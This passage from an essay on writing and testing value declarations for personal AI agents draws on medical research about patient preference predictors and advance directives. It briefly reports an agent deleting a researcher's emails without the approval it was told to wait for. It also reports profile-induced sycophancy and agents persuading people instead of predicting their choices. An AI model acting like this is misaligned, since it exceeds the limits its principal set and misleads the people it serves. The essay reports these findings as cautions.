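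Retrieval also involves more prediction than it seems to. Marchegiani's sample results list Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and her statement "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence that she may have wanted it. Both placements are guesses. Many registered donors, for example, would still want doctors to do everything to save them.

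The dilemma is also less clear-cut when there is some evidence, even if it is weak. A principal may never have mentioned night flights, but may have paid extra for late check-out, turned down early meetings after trips and complained about a noisy hotel. None of these is decisive, but together they make it more likely that the principal would refuse a night flight. Marchegiani would probably reply that combining such clues relies on what similar people tend to want, and so doesn't respect the individual's own values. That objection matters a great deal for decisions about life support, but when the agent is buying a plane ticket, most principals would presumably care more about getting the right one.

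*The Enduring Promise*, published a month before Marchegiani's article, answers earlier critics. It mainly argues that a predictor should be compared with the surrogates patients have now, who are often wrong and under great strain, rather than with certainty. Some patients have no surrogate. Families could use the prediction as one more piece of information or ignore it. A predictor could also give a reason that people can evaluate, such as a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke.

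That last suggestion brings the two sides closer together, because a prediction that comes with the original email is partly retrieval. But language models can invent sources, so someone would have to check that the email exists. A personal agent can cite real emails more easily than a fine-tuned model, because it can search the principal's messages before making a prediction and link to the ones it used.

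The defenders haven't yet tested a predictor of the kind they propose. They cite *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), in which Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners. This is encouraging, but simply predicting what most people want often works as well as asking partners. The models also learned from many people's survey answers rather than one person's writing, so the study provides little evidence about whether someone's emails would reveal their wishes.

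There is also disagreement about what a predictor should predict. The defenders would aim for the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. Their example is a patient who would refuse drugs through a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles. This is a reasonable way to treat someone who is unconscious. But an agent that applied it to shopping could cancel a principal's biscuits because it judged that they conflicted with the principal's deeper values, so a principal who wants that kind of help should ask for it explicitly.

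The philosopher Annoni argues that satisfying someone's presumed preferences isn't the same as respecting their autonomy. If it were, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo on the assumption that the patient would approve. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that when a person can decide, their current choice takes priority, and that others should turn to inferred values only when the person can't. The principal of a booking agent can nearly always decide, so by this reasoning the agent should ask, unless the question would be more trouble to the principal than it is worth.

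### A rule for when to ask

A simple calculation can decide when a question is worth the trouble. The agent should ask if:

chance of error × cost of error > cost of interruption

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the principal would object to the night flight, and that a wrong booking would do them $50 worth of harm, counting both money and annoyance. A question takes up $3 worth of their time and attention. If the agent books without asking, the expected loss is 0.20 × $50 = $10, which is more than $3, so it should ask. If the chance of an objection is only 5%, the expected loss is $2.50, and the agent should book without asking. At 6%, the expected loss is $3, the same as the loss from asking.

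The table applies the rule to some other invented cases, with the cost of an interruption always at $3.

| Situation | Chance of error | Cost of error | Expected loss | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night flight, no evidence of the principal's view | 20% | $50 | $10 | Ask |
| Night flight, after the agent finds messages in which the principal recommends them | 5% | $50 | $2.50 | Book |
| Night flight with free cancellation | 20% | $5 | $1 | Book and tell the principal |
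| Family holiday, non-refundable | 1% | $2,000 | $20 | Ask |

The agent can use both prediction and retrieval to apply this rule. A prediction gives it an initial estimate of the chance of error. Searching past messages takes the principal almost no effort and may lower that chance enough to make a question unnecessary. The case with free cancellation resembles what Rid and Wendler, who developed the original patient preference predictor, called a "weak default", in which the prediction stands unless a surrogate objects. For a flight, the principal can object directly, provided that the agent reports the booking while there is still time to cancel.

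The basic rule assumes that asking removes the error. If the principal approves whatever the agent suggests without reading it, the chance of error might fall only from 20% to 15%. The question then saves 0.05 × $50 = $2.50, which is less than it costs. A question that presents the agent's guess as the obvious answer could have this effect, like a pre-ticked box.

The rule also undervalues questions whose answers the agent can reuse. A 5% chance of error doesn't justify asking about one night flight. But if the principal is likely to face the same choice on four trips this year, and the agent would make the same mistake each time, the expected loss is 4 × $2.50 = $10. The agent should ask once and offer to add the answer to the declaration.

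The chance of error is the hardest number to estimate. An agent that puts it at 5% when it is really 20% will book the night flight when it should ask first. The principal can check for this by having the agent record its estimate for each booking. If the principal objects to one in five of the bookings that the agent gave a 5% chance of error, the agent is overconfident and should ask more often.

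For expensive decisions, a fixed limit avoids most of this uncertainty. A principal who doesn't trust any estimate below 1% can have the agent treat 1% as the minimum. The agent will then ask whenever a mistake could cost more than $300, since 0.01 × $300 = $3. In a declaration, this becomes "Ask me before you do anything that could cost me more than $300 to put right." Genasci Smith and colleagues would similarly require consent for high-stakes actions, but not approval of every step, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

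An agent may also fail to ask for approval when its instructions clearly require it. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta who told her agent in February 2026 to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without waiting. Withholding permission for actions that are hard to undo is safer than relying on the agent to ask.

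## Testing a declaration on new cases

A fair test of a declaration requires cases that were not used to write or correct it. The principal's satisfaction is a poor test, because principals rarely see the options the agent rejected and may have corrected the text until the agent gave the answers they wanted.

People can also prefer an agent that argues from their values even when it recommends the option those values don't favour. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read replies from three AI advisors to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or stay home and prepare for work. The researchers used each person's answers to a values questionnaire to work out which option their values favoured. In 40% of cases, people said they would consult the advisor that argued from their values but recommended the other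 option, compared with 31% for the advisor that matched both their values and the favoured option.

Some of them may have wanted a fresh perspective. Others may have preferred the "other" option all along, since nobody asked what they would do. Either way, how much they liked an advisor's reasons was a poor guide to whether the advisor would choose what their values favoured. The preference also disappeared when they considered using the same advisors for new tasks, and in 38% of cases they wouldn't let any of the three act for them.

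### Agents that people helped to write

The clearest evidence that satisfaction and accuracy don't always go together comes from a small study of home energy decisions, *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026). Twelve people in the UK each filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of each person for an agent to use.

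In a video interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and then tested it. They answered a question, such as one about a cheaper tariff that would cut off cookers and kettles on winter evenings, and read the agent's answer to the same question. If the two answers differed significantly, the AI revised the description, and the agent tried again if there was time.

Participants later answered questions about five new scenarios, and Fell had their agents answer the same questions separately. Some agents took the same side as their principal every time, while the least accurate one took the opposite side almost every time. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed, but they gave these ratings without seeing how their agents had answered the new questions.

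The agents made systematic mistakes. They never chose "neither support nor oppose", as people sometimes did, and they were more likely to express strong opinions. Their answers also varied less than people's did. In one scenario, a school offered to sell its spare solar power at a discount of up to 10p a unit, but asked buyers to accept a smaller discount to help fund its summer activities. The discounts people requested varied widely, while the agents' requests clustered around the middle of the scale.

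The agents also argued from abstract principles such as choice and transparency, while people talked about their own lives. One participant opposed letting energy suppliers control the heating of households on benefits, because a sick child might not be able to get warm. The agent identified the same risk but supported the plan and asked for "strong transparency and safeguards".

Another scenario proposed slowing down the charging of all electric cars when wind and solar power were scarce. Whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents argued from the needs of the electricity grid, while people worried about needing their car in an emergency. A declaration that covers only flights could fail in the same way when the agent has to hire a car.

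Agents did best on the questions where people agreed with each other, which are also the questions where the description matters least. Fell didn't run the agents without their descriptions, so the study can't show how much the descriptions helped. It does show that people can be very satisfied with an agent that often disagrees with them, but with 12 people and one model, it can't show how common this is.

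### How taking part creates trust

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" because helping to write the agent made people trust it while hiding its faults. The simplest reason is that the testing was limited, and by the end of the interview participants had mostly seen answers that matched their own or that the AI had corrected.

Fell also suggests several psychological causes. People tend to accept vague statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, as readers of horoscopes do (the Barnum effect). They value things more when they helped to make them (the IKEA effect). They may also prefer an answer that makes them look considerate. One participant wanted a discounted tariff to vary by time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change when they used power, and the participant decided that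 it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". Fell didn't test these causes separately, and the limited testing alone might explain the result.

Correcting the description also caused problems. Agents kept supporting discounted tariffs for poorer households until the description said explicitly that the principal preferred other kinds of help. One agent with this correction then opposed a new proposal because it included such a tariff, although its principal was neutral about the proposal. Similarly, a traveller who adds "no hotels near stations" after one noisy night could cause an agent to reject a hotel the traveller would have accepted.

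Some of the mismatches probably came from the people rather than the agents. Home energy is an unfamiliar subject, and someone with no settled view may answer differently on another day, so Fell doesn't treat the survey answers as a fixed record of what people really wanted. But ordinary changes of mind don't easily explain why the agents were never neutral, or why every clash about car charging went the same way. Participants couldn't see these patterns because they saw only their own agent. A company with many users could look for them by checking whether its agents resemble one another more than its users do.

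### What 86.7% agreement means

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), a study of care planning in Singapore, reported much better agreement. Fifteen people aged 40 and over trained an AI agent to speak for them about resuscitation. They told the agent which activities and goals mattered to them, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life when relatives disagree.

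In each round, participants recorded their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasoning. They then said whether they agreed with the agent, and could adjust their preferences before the next round. They agreed in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%.

That figure includes nine cases in which the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant chose, but the participant was then persuaded by its reasoning. Based on the individual choices Sim and colleagues list, the agent matched participants' first choices in 56 of 75 cases, or 74.7%. The majority-choice baseline would have matched 53, only three fewer.

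Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warns against treating 86.7% agreement as a measure of success. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Choo says high agreement could mean that the agent captured people's values, that people deferred to it, or that the model was simply agreeable.

In the nine cases where people came to agree with the agent, it had influenced them. They may have had good reasons, since someone who learns more about resuscitation can sensibly change their mind. But the agent had persuaded them to accept a different choice instead of predicting their own, and that difference is serious in an agent meant to speak for a patient. One participant said the agent gave her words for what she was feeling, and Choo points out that a system that supplies the words also shapes them.

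Easy cases explain some of the remaining agreement. In three of the five scenarios, 12 of the 15 participants made the same choice. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that the clearly poor outcomes in some scenarios may have steered people towards refusing resuscitation.

Several participants also found the agent too compliant. One called it "very agreeable", and another said it "just followed what I want". This may be because the agent received each person's answers from the previous round. In rounds two to five, it recommended the person's previous choice in 57 of 60 cases. Its recommendations matched 44 of the 60 new choices, while always repeating the previous choice would have matched 43. When people changed their choice, which happened 17 times, the agent recommended the new choice only twice.

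The agent may still have represented some people well. For a participant who refused resuscitation in all five scenarios, an agent that understood their values would have made the same predictions as one that copied their last answer. But many people want resuscitation after a treatable infection and refuse it when they have weeks to live, and an agent that understood their goals should have predicted those changes.

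Other research suggests that information about a user can make a model too agreeable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages from invented users. Many of the messages contained claims that the model should have challenged. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that stored memory profiles increased agreement in several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not in GPT 5.1.

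A value declaration is also a kind of user profile, although neither study tested agents that choose flights. A tester should keep hints of the preferred answer out of the test, because an agent that reads "Should I really pay $130 extra for the non-stop?" can guess what the principal wants to hear without consulting the declaration.

### How to run a test

Real searches are a good source of new cases, because they contain awkward combinations of price, time and comfort that people don't think to invent. Most of the cases should be ones on which sensible people would disagree, since Fell's agents did well on the others regardless. A few should be about subjects the declaration doesn't mention. It may help to have a friend choose the cases, because a principal who has just written a declaration tends to think of decisions it covers. Every case should allow the answer "ask me", so the principal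 can see whether the agent recognises a close decision.

The principal then records their own answers before seeing the agent's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled material for subjective tasks. Those who saw an AI model's suggestions often adopted them, and the model scored much higher against their labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. The suggestions also made people more confident, but no faster. A principal who reads the agent's choice before judging it is likely to inflate the agent's score in the same way.

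A few weeks later, the principal answers some of the cases again without looking at their first answers. This shows how consistent they are, which roughly limits how well any agent can do. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and some pairs were repeated in as many as ten sessions over two weeks. Participants almost never changed their answer on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, but on controversial pairs they departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on average.

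The limit is rough because an agent can be more consistent than its principal. Suppose a principal gives their usual answer to a question with two options 86% of the time. Their answers on two separate days will match about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). An agent that always gave the usual answer would match the principal's answer 86% of the time, so it would seem to predict the principal's answers better than the principal could.

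The agent then answers every case twice, once with the declaration and once without it. Everything else should stay the same, including the model and the wording of the case. Each run needs a fresh session with memory switched off, or the declaration may carry over into the run without it.

A survey experiment shows why this comparison is necessary. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used AI agents built from two-hour interviews to predict how 1,052 Americans would answer questions from a national social survey. They also had the same people answer the questions again two weeks later.

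| Basis for the prediction | Matched the person's answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| A two-hour interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency. The short paragraphs closed almost none of it. They described people's background and personality instead of how they make decisions, so a good declaration might do better. But their form is the closest in the table to what most people would type into a settings field.

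In the same study, a model that knew only basic facts such as a person's age, gender and politics gave the same answers as the person 61% of the time, and the same answers as a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time. With the person's interview and survey answers, the figures were 73% and 64%. Similarly, if an agent's choices in the run with a declaration are closer to its choices in the run without one than to the principal's choices, the agent is probably still acting mostly on the model's default leanings.

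### Working out the score

Suppose a principal tests an agent on 30 new travel cases, each with two options, and the agent matches their answers in 24. That is 80%, but luck matters a great deal in a test this small. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the agent's accuracy on cases of the same kind. For yes-or-no results from a small test, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a version called the Wilson interval. For 24 matches in 30, the calculation is:

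centre = (0.80 + 3.84/60) / (1 + 3.84/30) ≈ 0.766

margin = 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/30 + 3.84/3,600) / (1 + 3.84/30) ≈ 0.139

The interval is 0.766 ± 0.139, or about 63% to 90%. An agent that gets anywhere from a tenth to just over a third of such decisions wrong could plausibly have scored 80% on this test.

The simpler formula in most textbooks would give 66% to 94%, and it fails at the extremes, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains. If the agent had matched all 30 answers, that formula would put its accuracy at 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 89% to 100%.

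The score means little until the principal compares it with the other results. The last two rows of the table are invented.

| Test | Matches | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the declaration | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| Agent without the declaration (invented) | 19 of 30 | 63% | 46% to 78% |
| Principal answering again a month later (invented) | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |

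On these figures, the declaration raises the agent's score from 63% to 80%, which closes about three quarters of the gap to the principal's own consistency of 85%. Rewriting the declaration would therefore add little. If the principal had repeated only 80% of their own answers, rewriting it might add nothing.

The agent faced the same 30 cases with and without the declaration, so the declaration may have made a difference even though the first two intervals overlap. A better test uses only the cases where the agent's two choices differed. Suppose there were nine, and the choice made with the declaration was right in seven of them. If the declaration were equally likely to make a choice better or worse, a result at least this good would occur about 9% of the time. The declaration therefore probably helps, but the principal can't be certain.

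Testing more cases would make the score more precise. A score of 80 out of 100, for example, has a confidence interval of 71% to 87%. Few people would answer 100 imaginary questions about flights, but a principal can accumulate cases during ordinary use by occasionally making their own choice before looking at the agent's suggestion. They should also compare the score with the majority-choice baseline or calculate kappa.

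### Sorting the errors

The six cases that the agent got wrong are the most useful part of the test, because different mistakes need different remedies.

| Cause of the error | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration doesn't cover the case | No line in it bears on the decision | Add a line, or tell the agent to ask |
| The agent misjudges how much something matters | It cites the right line but makes the wrong trade-off | Add a threshold or a worked case |
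| The agent knows the answer but doesn't act on it | It names the right flight when asked, then books another | Change the tool or its permissions, not the text |
| The principal has no settled preference | They give a different answer the second time | Leave the text alone, or write "ask me" |

When an agent fails to act on a declaration, the text may not be at fault. In *AdaptArena* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, GPT-5-mini scored 29.8% for identifying what the user preferred but completed only 11.7% of the tasks. One of the most common errors was to sort products when the user wanted to filter them. An agent that made this error with "no hotels over $150" would put the cheapest hotels at the top of the list but could still book one for $180.

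An agent's account of why it chose a flight may not be accurate. The principal can check by changing the line of the declaration they suspect and running the case again. If the choice stays the same, that line probably wasn't the cause.

The direction of the errors also affects how to revise the declaration. If the agent wrongly chose the cheaper flight all six times, the declaration probably overstates how careful the principal is with money, and raising the threshold might correct most of the errors. If three choices were too cheap and three too expensive, changing the threshold would fix some and make others worse. The principal would then do better to look for a difference between the trips, such as who was travelling.

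A case is no longer new once the principal has used it to correct the declaration. An agent that scores 29 out of 30 after the corrections may only have learned the answers, as Fell's agents partly did in their interviews. The principal could set aside ten of the original cases until the corrections are finished, or write ten more.

Scores can also differ between kinds of decision, and Fell suggests limiting agents to actions for which they have shown good alignment. If the 24 correct answers were 14 of the 15 hotel cases and only 10 of the 15 flight cases, the principal could let the agent book hotels but choose flights themselves from options it sends.

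## Reviewing a declaration as preferences change

An agent that passes a test this month can choose badly next year with the same declaration. Some lines go out of date predictably. A parent who would pay $300 more for a non-stop flight with a four-year-old may happily change planes with a nine-year-old, even though the parent's values haven't changed. Others go out of date because the principal has come to want something else, which is harder to notice. Medical researchers have studied such changes by asking people the same questions about treatment weeks, months or years apart.

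### How often people change their minds

Two large reviews seem to disagree about how stable end-of-life preferences are. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found usable figures in 24 studies, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of those studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference at least once.

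The reviews partly counted different things. Auriemma and colleagues combined studies that reported the share of people who stayed the same with studies that reported the share of answers that did, while Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change. Suppose patients answer ten questions, and each answer has a 95% chance of staying the same, independently of the others. Then 95% of the answers are stable, but about 40% of the patients change at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Murali and colleagues also used the highest figure for change when a study reported several, which makes patients look less stable. A few of their studies treated patients who dropped out as unchanged, which has the opposite effect.

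Studies of older people in general have found that their preferences about life-sustaining treatment are fairly stable. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) found that 86% of 85 people in Granada kept the same preferences over 18 months. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) followed 5,646 older Americans who had reported whether their living wills asked to limit treatment. Only 700 of them, about 12%, changed their answer in eight years. But this study tracked what people had put in a document, which they may not update until long after they change their minds.

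### Whether values are steadier than choices

Murali and colleagues found that goals, such as extending life or reducing pain, changed about as often as preferences about specific treatments. The comparison is rough, because they didn't include it in their statistical model, but it gives no reason to review the general values in a declaration less often than its worked cases.

One study shows that values can look stable and still be a poor guide. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) asked 82 frail, recently ill older people in London to rate six priorities from 0 to 4, then repeated the questions after 12 and 24 weeks.

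| Priority | Rated 3 or 4 at the start | Rating stayed within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Extend life | 43% | 61% |
| Improve quality of life | 81% | 80% |
| Remain independent | 86% | 86% |
| Be comfortable | 89% | 86% |
| Support those close to me | 77% | 82% |
| Stay out of hospital | 82% | 81% |

These ratings barely changed, except for the wish to extend life. But when participants had to name their most important priority, 82% changed their answer at least once. Both results probably arose because most people thought nearly everything on the list was important, so their ratings had little room to change and their top priorities were nearly tied. Ratings for extending life, on which people disagreed much more, were also the least stable.

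A declaration that lists only things almost everyone values could stay true for years, even as the person who wrote it changes which ones take priority when they conflict.

The best evidence that the priorities behind people's choices last longer than the choices themselves comes from Sweden. In *Same, same, but different?*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) had 52 people pick and rank the ten most important of 37 cards about the end of life, such as "To be free of pain". Participants could also write their own cards. When they repeated the exercise five and a half to twelve months later, 60% of the typical participant's cards were the same. Two random picks of ten cards from 37 would share about 27%, so people were fairly consistent. Some still changed a great deal, including one participant whose top priority went from "To have my teddy bear with me" to the right to euthanasia.

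Eneslätt and colleagues also compared how 12 of the participants explained their choices, and concluded that their reasons were more stable than the cards they chose. This supports attaching a reason to each case in a declaration, because the reason may still hold after the choice has changed. But continuity is easier to see in two long explanations than in two lists of cards, so the difference in stability may be smaller than it appears.

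### More interviews find more changes

Some apparent changes are only stray answers, which people give because they misread a question or are tired that afternoon. Suppose that nobody's preferences ever change, but that each time researchers ask again, there is an independent 10% chance of a stray answer. That rate is realistic, since people in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiment departed from their usual answer on controversial pairs at least that often. After n further interviews, the share of people who seem to have changed at least once is:

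1 − 0.9ⁿ

Even if none of its participants had changed their mind, a study would report unstable preferences in 10% of them after one further interview, 19% after two and 47% after six.

Real studies show the same pattern. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues found that 81% of patients had stable preferences after one month, but 68% did when the follow-up lasted up to three months. Among the 15 best studies in Murali and colleagues' review, the share of patients who changed their preferences was about seven percentage points higher for each additional assessment. In the invented example, the share rises at about the same rate, from 10% to 47% over five extra interviews. Stray answers could therefore produce the whole trend, though real changes would also accumulate.

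Stray answers can't explain all of the changes, however. Three of the ten studies in which most patients changed their answers had assessed them only twice. With a yes-or-no question, stray answers could produce that much change between two assessments only if people were answering almost at random. In two of those three studies, patients had a planning conversation between the assessments, so some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

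Some people also return to earlier preferences. One group of researchers interviewed 189 people aged 60 and over with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease at least every four months for up to two years. Of these, 35% became more willing and then less willing to accept burdensome treatment for a chance of avoiding death, or the reverse. Nearly half went back and forth on whether they would risk disability to avoid death. Such reversals were common even among people whose health was stable, which suggests that passing moods or stray answers caused many of them.

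A principal should be slow to rewrite a line of the declaration because of one new answer. If stray answers occur 10% of the time, two in a row occur only 1% of the time, so the same question is worth asking again a few weeks later.

### What changes people's minds

Health, mood and understanding of the illness seem to affect preferences, but not in the same way for everyone. In the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who had recently been in hospital became more likely to want to die at home. Patients who felt hopeless shifted towards preferring quality of life over length, and those who misunderstood their prognosis shifted towards wanting more aggressive treatment. Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preferences across the nine studies that looked for one.

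People also fail to foresee how well they will adapt. Many patients can't imagine coping with a disability and say they would refuse aggressive treatment if they had one. Once disabled, they are often willing to accept even invasive treatment with limited benefits. Murali and colleagues connect this with projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's present preferences will last. A traveller who has never taken a baby on a plane could make the same mistake when writing rules for family holidays.

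Other changes are temporary. The American project that followed 401 older outpatients also interviewed 88 of them about two weeks after they left hospital. They wanted life-sustaining treatment, especially resuscitation and artificial feeding, less than they had at their previous annual interview. Several months later, their wishes had almost returned to what they were before. The Granada study found no effect of hospitalisation over 18 months, which fits a temporary dip, because many participants would have had time to recover.

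This makes some common advice look risky. Lecturio's *Advance Directives*, a guide for medical students, recommends updating a directive on admission to hospital. Checking it then makes sense because doctors may need it that night. But a patient who rewrites it in hospital should review it some months later, in case the new version reflects only how they felt that week. Similarly, a traveller who has just spent the night stranded at an airport is in a poor position to give an agent a permanent rule about connecting flights.

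The cause of a change in preference helps to show whether the change will last. A principal who stops flying short distances after learning how much carbon dioxide the flights produce will still have that reason next month. One who swears off an airline after a rude remark at the gate may have forgotten the remark by then.

### Changes that people don't notice

The highest stability figures come from a Dutch study that asked people to judge for themselves whether their preferences had changed. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, recruited 5,726 people with advance directives through a right-to-die society and a Christian patients' association. They sent questionnaires every 18 months for six years. About 97% to 98% of those who had experienced a life event, such as an illness or the death of a loved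 one, reported that their preferences were unchanged or had become stronger.

These people had unusually firm views, since only 7% of the Dutch population had a directive at all. The larger problem is that van Wijmen and colleagues asked people whether a life event had changed their preferences, instead of asking about the preferences each time and comparing the answers, so someone who had forgotten what they used to want would report no change.

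Such forgetting is common. In a 2008 study by Sharman and colleagues, people who had changed their minds about a treatment often misremembered their earlier choice as matching their current one. In the London study, some people expected their preferences to stay the same but gave different answers on the questionnaires, while others expected their preferences to change but gave the same answers.

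The right-to-die society's members also changed their documents more often than they reported changing their preferences. In each 18-month period, between 6% and 10% of those who had been through a life event amended their directive or made a new one, but fewer than 2% reported different preferences. Some may only have added a form or clarified an existing wish. Still, a principal who rereads a declaration and finds nothing wrong with it has learned little about whether it is up to date. A better check is to answer a few of the old test cases again before rereading the text.

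### When an old text conflicts with a present wish

Suppose a woman writes that she wants no life-prolonging treatment if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia, seems content and wants to live. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that her earlier decision should stand.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) begins by asking why we should respect a person's decision when it seems to be against their interests. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. This gives a dementia directive little authority, because its writer had never experienced dementia. Dworkin prefers the answer that the right to decide lets people shape their lives according to their own values. How a life ends is part of its shape, so the decision still counts after the person can no longer understand it. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

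Dworkin's main example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, because his plea is a new decision, even if it comes from weakness of will. If he begs because an accident has deranged him, Dworkin thinks they should refuse, even though he wants the transfusion just as much, because he can no longer overrule the decision he made when competent. Dworkin admits that the argument has "austere consequences" for a person with dementia who pleads to live. Doctors may be unable to refuse such a plea, but he thinks granting it violates the patient's autonomy, however humane their reasons.

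Dworkin also states limits to the argument. It applies only if the person made a decision about the situation they are now in, and a relative's guess based on the person's character isn't enough. It also assumes that someone with severe dementia is still the same person who wrote the directive. Dworkin concedes that if this is wrong, many of his conclusions about the rights of people with dementia fail.

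Dworkin later discussed a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, known as Margo, who painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order. A medical student who met her thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes override a directive that would hasten death when the patient, like Margo, can still enjoy and take part in her life. Her later lecture slides, *Advance Care Planning*, give three reasons for limiting such directives: people face barriers to making an informed choice, they are bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and following the directive may harm the person who now has dementia.

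The evidence on adaptation supports Dresser's point about prediction, but it doesn't refute Dworkin, who doesn't claim that people predict well. A woman could write that she wants no treatment even if she turns out to be happy, because she doesn't want her life to end that way. Dresser and Dworkin disagree mainly about the harm of following such a declaration. In *Toward a Humane Death with Dementia*, Dresser discusses a proposal to let people refuse ordinary food and water in advance, in case they develop severe dementia. She objects that the burden of respecting autonomy falls on a frail patient "who has no idea why food and water are no longer offered".

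*Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients* (Dresser, 2004) considers what families may decide when there is no clear directive. Dresser bases the decision on how much the patient can still gain or lose, and doesn't want doctors to give every possible treatment. Refusing antibiotic pills for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities would be unacceptable, while many people defend refusing a feeding tube for someone who is barely conscious. Chemotherapy in moderate dementia is a harder case, because the patient may not understand why the treatment is making them suffer.

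### Directives that are meant to overrule their writer

Some people want an earlier decision to override their later preferences. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, lets someone with a mental illness agree in advance to compulsory treatment in a future crisis, even if they refuse it at the time. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, the writer can't revoke such a directive in the circumstances it was written for.

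The case for these directives is strongest in bipolar disorder, where episodes recur and the person has been through them before. Gergel and Owen (2015) argue in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* that someone who knows mania will almost certainly harm them enormously may reasonably prefer to let people they trust enforce treatment. One of Dresser's objections doesn't apply here, because the writer isn't guessing about an unfamiliar state. As in the case of the deranged Jehovah's Witness, the person can also expect to recover and judge what happened.

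A self-binding directive prevents the most harm if doctors act on it early in an episode, when the person may still be able to decide. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies the main concern as how to be certain that the person's capacity is impaired. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes contracts that others would enforce while the patient is probably still competent. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, but according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, very few patients there have completed one.

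### When the principal can still decide

Most users of personal agents are competent, and for them the dispute mostly doesn't arise. Dworkin would follow a competent person's new wish even if it came from weakness, and Dresser's concern for the present person supports doing the same. If a principal requested vegetarian food in the declaration but now asks for a steak, the agent should order the steak.

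If a user whose declaration asks for vegetarian food orders a steak, the agent shouldn't delete that line. One steak may be an exception, a lapse or the start of a change, and the agent can't tell which. It could mention the conflict once and ask whether the line still applies. Inferring the answer from behaviour would be risky. Dworkin points out that many smokers would prefer not to smoke. An agent that treated every cigarette as a revised preference would help them keep smoking.

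A competent principal may still want some protection from their own impulses. A declaration can provide it by asking for a delay, such as "If I ask you to buy clothes after midnight, wait until nine and check that I still want them." The agent then follows whatever the principal wants in the morning. Anything stricter, such as a block on gambling payments, should be set up through the bank, because the principal's next message can override the declaration.

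If a principal develops dementia, an agent may not detect it. It could keep shopping according to a declaration that no longer reflects the principal's preferences, or carry out confused requests that would once have alarmed them. Ideally, the declaration names a trusted person for the agent to contact if requests become unusual. That person could then arrange for someone with legal authority to take over.

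### When to review and what should expire

Medical research doesn't establish how often a principal should review a declaration. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, report that the evidence doesn't show how often patients should review their plans, or which parts. Some ways of carrying out a review have better support than any particular interval.

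| Rule | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Give an end date to facts that will change | "Until my daughter is eight" | No study needed |
| Review after an illness, a bereavement or another major change | A new job with more travel | Mixed evidence from patients |
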